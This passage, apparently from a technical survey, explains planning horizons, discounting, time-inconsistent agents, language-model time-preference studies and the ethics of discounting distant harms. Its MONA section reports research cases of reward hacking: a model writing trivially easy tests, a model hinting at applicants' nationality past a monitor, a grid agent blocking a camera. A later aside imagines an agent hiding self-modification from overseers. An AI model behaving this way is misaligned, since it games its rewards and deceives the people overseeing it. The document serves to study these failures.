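Staying is now better. If the exit is two places away, by the same calculation, overtaking is better with two or three steps left, and staying is better with four. Without a deadline, the car should never overtake, because it eventually reaches the exit even if it stays.

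Standard methods assume that the best action depends only on the current state, so the designer has to add the remaining time to the state. A floor of 25 tiles with a horizon of 100 steps then has 2,500 combinations of tile and time. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (2020) applies this method to the upkeep of structures and adds a final state to mark the end. In one of its models, the state also includes how fast the structure is deteriorating, and the number of states grows with the square of the horizon.

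Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning researchers had often left the clock out. Many algorithms learn the value of a state s by moving their estimate towards a target after each step. If the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the target is

r + γv(s′), or r alone if the run has ended

If the time limit ends some runs just after state s but not others, an agent without a clock gets two different learning targets for what looks like the same state. Its estimate settles on an average of the two, which is wrong at every time step. The apparent chance of the run ending in a state also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays in one state for all T steps, the run ends there once in T visits, but if it always leaves that state, the run never ends there.

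One test used a small grid with two goals, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and runs lasted three steps. An agent that could see how much time was left stayed put when both goals were too far away to reach. Without that information, an agent headed for the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time, and incurred penalties for the moves.

They also compared a standard algorithm, PPO, with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, most of them with a limit of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the agents without this input often kept up at first and then stopped improving. As they became more skilful, more of their runs reached the time limit, so the conflicting targets became more common. With γ = 1, these agents' performance often collapsed. A lower γ hides the problem because it reduces the weight of the rewards that the time limit cuts off.

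### A value for everything after the horizon

The usual remedy for end effects is a terminal value, a number that the designer adds to the score at step H to stand in for everything afterwards. Energy planners call it a salvage value, which credits a plant for the years of life it has left when the horizon ends.

Suppose a wind turbine costs 400 to build and 5 a year to run, a gas turbine costs 100 to build and 30 a year to run, and both last 25 years and produce the same amount of power. The table shows the cost a planner counts for each turbine, by the number of years left before the horizon. The salvage value is a refund of the unused share of the building cost, which is what the formula in Ruiz Manuel and colleagues gives without discounting.

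| Years left | Wind, no salvage value | Gas, no salvage value | Wind, with salvage value | Gas, with salvage value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 525 | 850 | 525 | 850 |
| 12 | 460 | 460 | 252 | 408 |
| 5 | 425 | 250 | 105 | 170 |

Without a salvage value, the planner switches to gas in the last twelve years, but with one it chooses wind throughout. A salvage value based on building costs can differ from what the plant will be worth after the horizon. A gas turbine built five years before the horizon gets a salvage value of 80, even if a law will ban it the year after the horizon. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues report that, in the few studies on the question, end effects remained even with both salvage values and discounting.

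Foresters face the same choice between a longer horizon and a better end condition. *Planning horizons and end conditions for sustained yield studies* (2014) argues that long simulations are a poor substitute for specifying the state the forest should end in. It concedes that this state is hard to define when a forest has several uses.

For F *goal*, the correct terminal value of a state is the highest probability of still reaching the goal from there. On the route that arrives at step 101, the robot is one step from the flag at step 100, so the terminal value is 1 and the route beats the 1 per cent gamble. Any estimate above 0.01 would lead to the same choice. If every estimate is within η of the true value and the agent acts optimally after step H, it loses at most 2η, because the estimates may undervalue the best plan by η and overvalue the chosen one by η. Without discounting, this bound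 does not shrink as H grows. With discounting, the bound is 2γᴴη, so even bad estimates do little harm if the horizon is distant enough.

Estimating the terminal value brings back the original difficulty. With a perfectly accurate terminal value, the goal changes from "by step H" back to "eventually", and no algorithm can learn that value from a number of samples fixed in advance. In the two-action environment, the correct terminal value of the starting state is 1 for every p above zero and 0 for p = 0. If the MDP is fully known, linear programming can compute the correct value, but then the designer does not need the horizon.

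Learning algorithms can also estimate the terminal value from experience. Pardo and colleagues recommend this for tasks that have no real deadline, where the time limit only serves to restart the agent in varied situations. When time runs out, the algorithm adds its current estimate of the last state's value instead of zero. Adding zero would treat the time limit as a real ending, and the agent would learn to meet a deadline that the task does not have. A one-legged robot trained with these estimates in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. The method depends on reliable estimates, so the agent needs enough experience of the states where its runs stop.

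### A one-step horizon with an overseer's foresight

A designer may also choose a short horizon for safety and leave the long-term judgement to people. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for agents whose reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. Such agents may learn "reward hacking", which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer would reject. The paper focuses on hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

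MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training adjusts each action to maximize only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This is equivalent to γ = 0. The one-step window starts afresh at every action, so it is a moving horizon with no final step that the agent approaches. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approved of each step in advance. It gains nothing in training from preparing a hack that pays off later.

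Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in the first two.

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its code did worse on independent tests.
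- A language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor did not detect. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no noticeable difference to its performance.
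- In a grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees this happen. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and pushed both boxes in. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushed in one box and stopped.

The language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the authors designed all three settings to allow a hack. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they do not show how common such hacks are in ordinary training.

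The grid-world experiments also tested longer horizons, with the approval added at the end as a terminal value. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but a longer horizon also made hacking more likely. The paper favors a sharp cutoff over discounting here because a cutoff gives full weight to the next few rewards and none to later ones, which is useful in this setting even though it harms an agent with an eventual goal.

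The method depends on where the approval comes from. One experiment on the loan task replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job. The agent learned to pass the nationality to that copy, and the hacking returned. The overseer therefore has to base approval on a prediction, without seeing the outcome.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied how hard it is to learn such approval. In the data released from the original grid-world experiments, agents hacked in 91.5 per cent of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where 99.9 per cent of runs went as intended. With approval from a trained classifier, Heath's best agent also never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have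 had time to learn the hack either. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer cannot recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a brilliant move that experts first took for a mistake and that an overseer would probably not have approved. The method also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect, or misleading the overseer about the present action. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks. They intend it for much more capable systems, where a loss of performance may be worth accepting because people can no longer tell brilliant plans from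 harmful ones.

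## When an agent abandons its own plan

An agent that discounts geometrically or works towards a fixed deadline may choose badly by the standard of the original goal, but it keeps to its plan unless it learns something new. Some other ways of weighting time make an agent time-inconsistent, meaning that it abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new.

### How a preference reverses

Suppose an agent gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + d), the simplest hyperbolic weighting. It can have a reward of 1 at some step or a reward of 1.5 one step later. When the smaller reward is ten steps off, the two are worth

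1/11 ≈ 0.091 and 1.5/12 = 0.125

so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. Ten steps later, the smaller reward is immediate and worth 1, while the larger one is worth 1.5/2 = 0.75. The agent takes the smaller reward, although it has received no news in the meantime. The two are worth the same when the smaller reward is one step away, and the preference reverses after that.

Many people choose the same way. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, 30 days later, prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

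The reversal happens because the later date loses weight relative to the earlier one as both approach. With weights 1/(1 + d), the later reward has 92 per cent of the earlier one's weight when the earlier one is ten steps off, but only 50 per cent when it is immediate. With geometric weights the ratio is

γᵈ⁺¹ / γᵈ = γ

at every distance. An agent with γ above 2/3 waits for the 1.5 whether the choice is near or far. An agent with γ = 0.6 takes the smaller reward, but it planned to do so from the start.

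### Which weights keep an agent to its plan

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on delay, geometric ones alone are consistent. The derivation is short. Let w(d) be the weight at delay d. An event that is d steps away now will be d − 1 steps away at the next step, so its weight changes from w(d) to w(d − 1). To rank all plans as before, the agent has to multiply the weights of all future events by the same positive number α:

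w(d − 1) = α w(d)

Each weight is then 1/α times the one before it, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α.

Writers often repeat this result without its condition that weights depend only on delay. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) state that almost all discounting other than the geometric kind leads to inconsistent preferences. They infer that an artificial general intelligence whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent. But weights can also depend on the date or on the agent's age, and then there are as many consistent weightings as there are sequences of weights.

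Lattimore and Hutter characterised all of them in 2011 and in a 2014 journal version. Let wₖ(t) be the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to a reward at step t. The agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ w₁(t) for every step t from k onwards

Multiplying all the remaining weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Conversely, if the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, someone can offer the agent a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at the other, with sizes chosen so that it prefers one before the change and the other after it. In the opening example, the smaller reward is 0.67 times the larger, and 0.67 lies between the weight ratios of 0.92 before the change and 0.5 after it.

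| Weight given at step k to step t | Consistent? | Multiple αₖ |
|---|---|---|
| γᵗ⁻ᵏ (geometric) | yes | γ¹⁻ᵏ |
| 1 up to a fixed step H, then 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1/t², counted from a fixed origin | yes | 1 |
| 1/(1 + t − k)², counted from the present | no | none |
| 1/(1 + t − k) (hyperbolic) | no | none |
| 1 for the next H steps, then 0 (moving horizon) | no | none |

The third and fourth rows use the same formula and differ only in where the count starts. An agent that counts from a fixed origin can keep its initial weights. *A Model-Free Universal AI* accordingly calls any sequence of non-negative weights with a finite sum a "time-consistent discount sequence", and gives the geometric sequence as one example.

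A consistent agent may still treat similar choices differently at different ages. Suppose an agent weights reward at step t by 1/t² and can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step. It takes the 1 at any step up to the fourth and waits from the fifth onwards. This is not a reversal, because at step 1 the agent already prefers to wait when it faces the choice at those later steps.

Such weights arise when the agent doesn't know how long a run will last. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) shows that the equivalence between geometric discounting and a random end extends to other weights, with each step's weight equal to the probability that the run reaches it. Suppose the run reaches step t with probability 1/t². An agent at step 10 knows the run has lasted that long, so it divides the remaining probabilities by 1/100.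 This leaves their ratios unchanged, so the agent stays consistent.

The same reasoning applies to hyperbolic weights that come from an unknown but constant risk that the run will end. An agent that remembers how long it has survived counts those weights from the start of the run and keeps to its plan. It abandons the plan only if it resets its risk estimate to the original value at every step.

This kind of consistency makes planning take more computation, because the best action can depend on the agent's age. With weights 1/t², the next step's weight is 0.25 times the current one at step 1, 0.83 times at step 10 and 0.98 times at step 100. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a separate table of action values for each step up to a cutoff, whereas geometric weights need only one table.

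### The moving horizon

A moving horizon avoids the end effects of a fixed one because the agent never gets closer to its last step. But at each step the window extends to a date the agent previously gave no weight, and this can change its plan.

Suppose a prize is worth t if the agent takes it at step t, and the agent can take it only once. At step t, an agent that looks three steps ahead without discounting compares prizes of t, t + 1, t + 2 and t + 3, so it plans to wait until step t + 3. At step t + 1 it can also see a prize of t + 4, so it postpones by another step, and it keeps postponing in this way forever and never gets a prize.

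An agent with γ = 0.99 takes the prize at step 99 or 100, which tie for best. Waiting one more step is better only if 0.99(t + 1) is greater than t, which is true for t below 99. An agent with a fixed end at step 1,000 takes the prize at that step. Both follow the plan they made at step 1. A consistent agent can still be impatient: one with weights 1/t² also follows its plan, but that plan is to take the prize immediately, because t/t² falls from the first step.

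The moving-horizon agent strictly prefers to wait every time, so a rule for breaking ties would not help it. Such a rule would solve the problem for the robot that puts off pressing a button because it loses nothing by waiting.

An agent can wait forever even when the prize is bounded. In Lattimore and Hutter's version, the prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and an agent that considers only the present step and the next one never takes it. They point out that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth, which is a moving horizon. This seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few strategic games have rewards of this form.

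Postponement can also be useful. In Pardo and colleagues' two-state example, an agent with a fixed horizon of ten steps jumps into the trap at the last step. An agent with a moving window of ten steps always plans to jump at the window's last step, which it never reaches, so it never jumps. With a window of one step, as in MONA, the agent has no plan to abandon, because rewards at later steps don't affect its choice.

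### Small inconsistencies do little harm

Computers round numbers and cut off long calculations, so few real agents satisfy the condition exactly. Lattimore and Hutter prove that nearly consistent weights lead to little regret. Regret is the difference in value between the best plan and what the agent will actually do, measured by the weights it has at the start.

Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights used at steps j and k, added up over the steps that are still ahead at both times. Let t be a step after which the best plan has an expected value of at most ε left. With rewards between 0 and 1,

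regret ≤ ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t)

This covers an agent that discounts geometrically but always plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon for an error of 0.01 is 917 steps. If the agent plans to that depth, each time it moves forward a step, one more step enters at the far end of its planning window. On a common scale, these new steps have weights γ⁹¹⁷, γ⁹¹⁸ and so on, which sum to at most 0.01. The term D(1, t) is also at most 0.01, so the regret is at most 0.02, while the total value can be nearly 100.

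For the undiscounted agent that looks three steps ahead, the same formula allows a regret of up to 8. Measured by its initial weights, the agent can earn at most 4 from rewards of this size, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lattimore and Hutter also construct environments in which the regret comes close to the bound, so no general bound could be much lower.

Discounting within a short window may be enough in some cases. An agent with γ = 0.99 that looks just three steps ahead still takes the growing prize at about step 100, because it only needs to compare each step with the next.

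### Naive, precommitting and sophisticated agents

What an inconsistent agent does depends on whether it foresees its own change of mind. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and finish, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the three plans are worth

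- finishing at once: 2 × 4 = 8
- continuing, then taking 3 at step 2: 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5
- continuing, then waiting for step 3: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9

At step 2, however, the agent will give steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. Taking the 3 immediately will then be worth 9, and waiting only 6.

A naive agent assumes that it will keep to its plan. It continues, expecting 9, but changes its mind at step 2 and ends up with a plan worth 5 by its original weights. A precommitting agent binds itself at step 1 to wait at step 2, and gets 9 if binding carries no penalty. A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself predicts what it will do at step 2, so it takes the 8.

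An agent may be willing to pay to bind itself to its plan. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that weights a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d) and can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so the agent prefers to wait, but on Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it would take the 16. On Monday it would therefore pay up to 2 to stop itself from taking the money on Tuesday. People do something similar when they promise to give a roommate $1,000 if they don't clean their own room by tomorrow.

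Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a machine able to rewrite its own utility function could instead replace the weights 1/(1 + d) with 1/(1 + d + m), where m is the time since the change. The sum d + m is the time from the change to the reward, so each reward's weight stays the same as time passes and the agent's preferences are consistent. The new weights are a counterexample to Miller and Yampolskiy's claim about almost all non-geometric discounting, unless "almost all" covers only weights that depend on delay alone. The outcome also depends on when the agent makes the change. It will wait for the 30 if it makes the change on Monday, but take the 16 if it waits until Tuesday to do so.

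An artificial agent might leave its preferences as they are because it can't change them, or because it finds it easier to restrict what its future self can do. It may also delay the change to hide from its overseers that it can modify itself. If its weights are counted from a date, the agent also needs a reliable clock. If a copy of the agent travelled close to the speed of light, less time would pass for the copy, and it and the original could disagree when they met again.

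Lattimore and Hutter model the sophisticated agent as a series of players in a game, one for each time step. Each player chooses one action using its own discount weights, given what the later players will do. A policy is an equilibrium if, after any history, no player can gain by changing only its own action. They prove that such a policy exists if the numbers of actions and observations are finite, rewards are bounded, and the expected value of the distant future tends to zero.

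There may be several equilibria, though, as in the earlier example of a prize that grows by 1 per step and an agent that looks three steps ahead. If the player at step 8 will take the prize, the players at steps 5, 6 and 7 prefer to wait for it. The player at step 4 cannot see that far, so it takes the prize. In equilibrium, every fourth player is willing to take the prize, and the first willing player can be at step 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the player at step 1 can choose among these equilibria, the agent takes the prize at step 4. This is better than nothing, but far below the 100 that an agent with γ = 0.99 collects. Lattimore and Hutter regard the lack of a unique answer as another reason to choose consistent weights from the start.

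### A simulated procrastinator

Lamont and colleagues tested some of these predictions in 2017 with AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. Their agent faced the choice described earlier, between a reward of 4 now and 1,000 after five steps without reward. At each of 200 steps, they compared the agent's action with the one it had planned at the previous step and counted any mismatch as inconsistent.

In the experiments, the agent took no inconsistent actions under geometric weights for any γ tested, from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It also took none under power weights of t⁻¹·⁰¹, where t counts from the agent's first step, but its behaviour under these weights changed with age. It took only the small reward for about 100 steps, then sometimes waited for the large one, and finally always waited.

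With hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + κd), they tried eleven values of κ from 1 to 3. Only κ = 1.8 produced inconsistent actions, and with that value all 200 were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take the reward of 4 now and start working towards the reward of 1,000 at the next step. It never started, so it earned 792 instead of 33,000.

The run at κ = 1.8 clearly shows endless postponement, but the value 1.8 is doubtful. By the paper's formula, for every κ up to 3, the reward of 1,000 is worth at least 62 to an agent about to start, while the small rewards it would give up are worth less than 10 in total. By the same formula, delaying the start by one step is better only if κ is above about 8. So the agent should have gone for the 1,000 immediately in all eleven runs. Instead it was short-sighted for every κ up to 1.8 and far-sighted above that, even though a larger κ means steeper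 discounting. The program may have used different weights from those in the paper, or its planner, which samples possible futures, may have misjudged their values.

The test for inconsistency was also narrow. The planner looked only 10 steps ahead with geometric and hyperbolic weights, and 7 with power weights, so every agent had a moving horizon. Some far-sighted agents planned to collect the 1,000 and then return to the small reward, because the next 1,000 was still beyond the horizon. When they got there, they went for the next 1,000 instead. The test did not count this change of plan, because it checked each action only against the plan made one step earlier. Lamont and colleagues chose this check because the later part of a plan was unreliable near the cutoff.

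### Time preference in language models

Several groups have measured time preference in language models by asking them to choose between money now and more money later. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), the choice is between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimate the sum that the model values as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the model gives money at that delay a weight of 1/2. For GPT-4o (2024), a hyperbolic curve fits these weights closely and a geometric one fits poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improves with model size.

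A hyperbolic curve measured on a single date does not show that a model would reverse its preferences. An agent whose weights fall as 1/(1 + t) from a fixed date gives the same curve on that date and never reverses. To distinguish this agent from one that does reverse, a test must offer a choice between two delayed rewards, such as $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and then offer the same choice again when the $100 is available immediately. *Utility Engineering* and *EconEvals* (2025) always offer the smaller sum immediately, so neither tests for a reversal.

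Another limitation is that some results cover only models that choose consistently. *Utility Engineering* leaves models without a consistent curve out of its main analysis, and *EconEvals* reports an implied interest rate only if a model's choices are consistent enough. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the fitted choices of most models lack the expected pattern, in which a model becomes more willing to wait as the later reward grows and less willing as the delay lengthens.

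Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discount several times less steeply than people. On a standard questionnaire, the models' hyperbolic rate was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At a rate of 0.005, money 100 days away keeps two thirds of its value, and at 0.013 it keeps 43 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model more biased towards the present and a somewhat larger one more patient.

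They also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, given a stated deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. A discount rate fitted to Qwen3-4B's answers would be weak evidence of how it values time.

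*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems in twelve models that chose between sums of around 20 cents. Some models gave the same answer in every trial, and others answered almost at random. Telling two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, to be oriented towards the future or the present strongly changed their choices. GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future.

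Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, tried to measure present bias directly with only two questions per model. They asked seven models what sum in one year, and what sum in ten years, would be as good as $100 today. They fitted the answers with a formula that gives a reward t years away a weight of βδᵗ and an immediate reward a weight of 1. If β is below 1, the agent favours immediate rewards and can reverse its preferences. If δ is above 1, later rewards count for more than earlier ones.

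The paper reports a δ above 1 for four models, but its own data rule this out. By its formula, δ can exceed 1 only if a model asks for less money after ten years than after one. The models' median answers were between $100 and $110 for one year and between $150 and $310 for ten, so every δ is below 1. Some of these answers imply a β above 1. For example, $100 and $310 give δ = 0.88 and β = 1.13. An agent with those weights could plan to take an early reward and then decide to wait, the opposite of the usual reversal. But with only two answers per model, the model is just as likely to have treated the two questions differently.

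A model's measured preference is also easy to change by altering its internal activations. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a direction in the activations of Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers, and added or subtracted it while the model was choosing. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, the unmodified model recommended waiting only if the later payment was at least 2.67 times the earlier one. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. The changes to the activations were deliberately large. The prompt also asked what the user should choose, so the answers may reflect the model's idea of good advice more than any preference of its own.

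An agent may also make short-sighted choices because it fails to look ahead, rather than because it discounts later outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies sequences of choices in which a model has to work out the later consequences. It fits a geometric discount factor and, separately, allows for a model that considers only the next step. Such a model values its actions the same way as a perfect planner with a discount factor of 0. Questions about whether to take money now or later cannot reveal a failure to look ahead, because the prompt states the later consequence.

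## How much a distant catastrophe counts

An agent can look ahead accurately, keep to its plan and still accept a disaster that it could easily prevent. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a catastrophe at step T would end all reward from then on. The catastrophe costs it

γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² + … = γᵀ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the loss is 0.0043, so the agent would accept the catastrophe in exchange for an extra reward of 0.005 now, which is half of one per cent of its reward for one step. At γ = 0.999, the loss is 368, more than a third of the value of the agent's whole future. With a fixed horizon that ends before step 1,000, the loss is exactly zero.

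Losing all reward after the effective horizon lowers the agent's total weighted reward by no more than the error the observer accepts by stopping there, because the formula for the loss is the same as the tail bound. If rewards are bounded, no choice of weights can avoid this. When a prefix determines the total to within a small error, even a catastrophe that ends all later reward can change the total only slightly.

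Increasing the penalty for the catastrophe offsets only a limited amount of delay. If the designer makes the penalty a million times as large, then at γ = 0.99 a further delay of 1,375 steps brings the discounted penalty back to its original value.

The agent's concern grows as the catastrophe approaches. At step 900, with 100 steps to go, the catastrophe counts as a loss of 37, and the agent would give up 36 to prevent it if it still could. The agent has not changed its mind, because a loss of 37 at step 900 is worth 0.0043 at step 0, and it took that fully into account when it accepted the bargain.

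### The length of a step

How quickly a discount factor shrinks an event's weight in ordinary time depends on how long the designer makes each step. At γ = 0.99, the weight halves with every 69 steps of delay. That is just over a minute for an agent that acts once a second, about ten weeks for one that acts once a day, and 69 years for one that acts once a year. For these three agents, a catastrophe 1,000 steps away is respectively 17 minutes, nearly three years and a thousand years away.

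An engineer who changes how often an agent acts can unintentionally change the weight it gives the future. Suppose a robot acts once a second, and an upgrade lets it act twice a second. If the discount factor γ stays at 0.99, a disaster 1,000 seconds away moves from step 1,000 to step 2,000, and its weight falls from 0.00004 to 0.000000002. To keep the old weights, the engineer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995. If each step becomes k times shorter, the new factor is γ to the power 1/k.

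To discount by 1 per cent a year, an agent that acts once a second needs a γ of about 0.9999999997.

### "Never" becomes "not soon"

Discounting also weakens a goal that forbids the catastrophe outright. Under discounted LTL, "never touch water" scores 1 − λⁿ if the robot first touches water at step n, so a late failure scores almost as well as none. With λ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 1,000 scores 0.99996. A policy that has a one in ten thousand chance of failing at the first step and is safe afterwards scores 0.9999. The discounted agent therefore prefers the policy that is certain to fail, even though that policy scores 0 under the original goal and the other scores 0.9999.

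Many real risks recur. Suppose the robot starts on dry ground and then has a constant chance h of touching water at each step. It first fails at step n with probability (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹h, so its average score is

1 − (λh + λ²(1 − h)h + λ³(1 − h)²h + …) = (1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λh)

With λ = 0.99, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per step scores 0.9999, and a policy with a one-in-ten-thousand chance scores 0.990. The second policy fails a hundred times as often, but its score is less than 0.01 lower. A learning algorithm that is allowed to fall 0.01 short of the best score may output the second policy even if a perfectly safe one exists. If each step lasts one second, the second policy fails after 2.8 hours on average.

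This tolerance partly explains why discounted safety is learnable. Alur and colleagues point out that in the earlier example, where one action is safe and the other has a small chance of leaving the safe state, any policy scores highly under discounting if that chance is small enough. The learner doesn't need to detect the rare disaster, because it barely affects the score.

Without discounting, however, the goal gives no guidance to a robot that cannot avoid a constant risk. If the risk at each step is h, the probability of staying dry for n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ, which tends to zero for every h above zero. A robot that fails once in a million steps and one that fails once in ten thousand are both certain to fail eventually, so both score 0. A robot that cannot make its risk exactly zero therefore has no reason to reduce it unless the goal is discounted.

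| λ | Risk of one in a million per step | Risk of one in ten thousand per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 0.999999 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0 | 0 |

The safer policy ranks first for every λ between 0 and 1. But the size of the difference between the two policies matters when the agent can gain something else by taking the larger risk, or has to learn the risks from samples. The difference is under 0.01 at λ = 0.99 and about 0.49 in the next two rows, where the average time until a random end lies between the two policies' average times to failure.

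### Whether later harms should weigh less

Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether a harm matters less because it comes later. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, and called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and a product of "weakness of the imagination".

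Ramsey distinguished discounting enjoyment from discounting money. Someone who can lend at 5 per cent interest is equally pleased with £100 now and £105 in a year, because they can exchange one for the other. It doesn't follow that they value next year's enjoyment less than this year's. Economists now connect the two rates with a formula named after Ramsey. For a constant population in steady growth, it is

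r = ρ + αg

Here r is the return on capital and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The number α measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If α is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The term ρ is the pure rate of time preference, which reduces the weight of welfare itself for each year of delay. It plays the same role as an agent's γ, and with one-year steps a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a ρ of about 1 per cent.

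Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued against the pure rate in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They examined the usual reasons for discounting, including that later effects are less certain and that later people will probably be richer. Each reason may justify giving some later effects less weight, but time is only a rough guide to when it applies. Distance in space is also a rough guide to many things that matter, yet nobody concludes that harms should count for less with each mile. Cowen and Parfit argued that planners should account for each reason directly. For example, a planner who is unsure whether buried waste will leak should lower the probability of a leak, not the importance of the people it would poison.

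Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* (delta is another symbol for the pure rate), reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate should be zero. He suggests that they may agree because they neglect agent-relative reasons, which depend on a person's own ties to others. Just as parents may care more about their children than about strangers, a generation may care more about its own members and their children than about remote descendants. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, trace this view to David Hume and think it probably matches public attitudes around the world.

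The argument from special ties is weakest for catastrophes. Mogensen discusses Parfit's objection that such ties give no reason to discount grave harms. A father may spend his money on his daughter's birthday rather than a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's well to pay for the party. Special ties also fit geometric weights badly. People who will live in 500 years and people who will live in 600 are about equally strangers to us, yet a rate of 1 per cent a year gives the later group only 37 per cent of the earlier group's weight.

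### Stern, Nordhaus and the year 2200

The dispute became practical in 2006, when a British government study led by the economist Nicholas Stern recommended rapid cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. The Stern Review set the pure rate at 0.1 per cent a year, solely to allow for the possibility of human extinction. Nordhaus (2006) replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* that the review's conclusions depended on this choice. His own model used a pure rate of 3 per cent, falling to about 1 per cent over 300 years, which he chose to match actual interest rates and saving.

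| Pure rate per year | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years | Deaths in 500 years with the weight of one death today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.007 | 145 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.0000004 | 2.6 million |

The weights at 0.1 and 3 per cent differ by a factor of 17 after a century and by a factor of 1.6 million after five centuries. Nordhaus's falling rate discounts the distant future much less than a constant 3 per cent does. If it falls steadily, the weight after 500 years is about 0.00035, roughly 900 times the figure in the last row.

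Nordhaus tested the Review's low discount rate with an invented example in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce world output by 0.01 per cent every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, under the Review's model, it would be worth paying 15 per cent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle, and he calls this result absurd.

The figure is large because it covers so many years. At 0.1 per cent, all the years from 2200 onwards together weigh as much as about 820 present years. If a given percentage loss is equally bad at every level of income, as the Review assumed, losing 0.01 per cent of consumption in each of those years is as bad as losing about 8 per cent of one year's consumption now. This calculation leaves out population growth and other details, but it gives the right order of magnitude. At a constant 3 per cent, the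 same years together weigh as much as six weeks of the present, and the justified payment falls to about 0.001 per cent.

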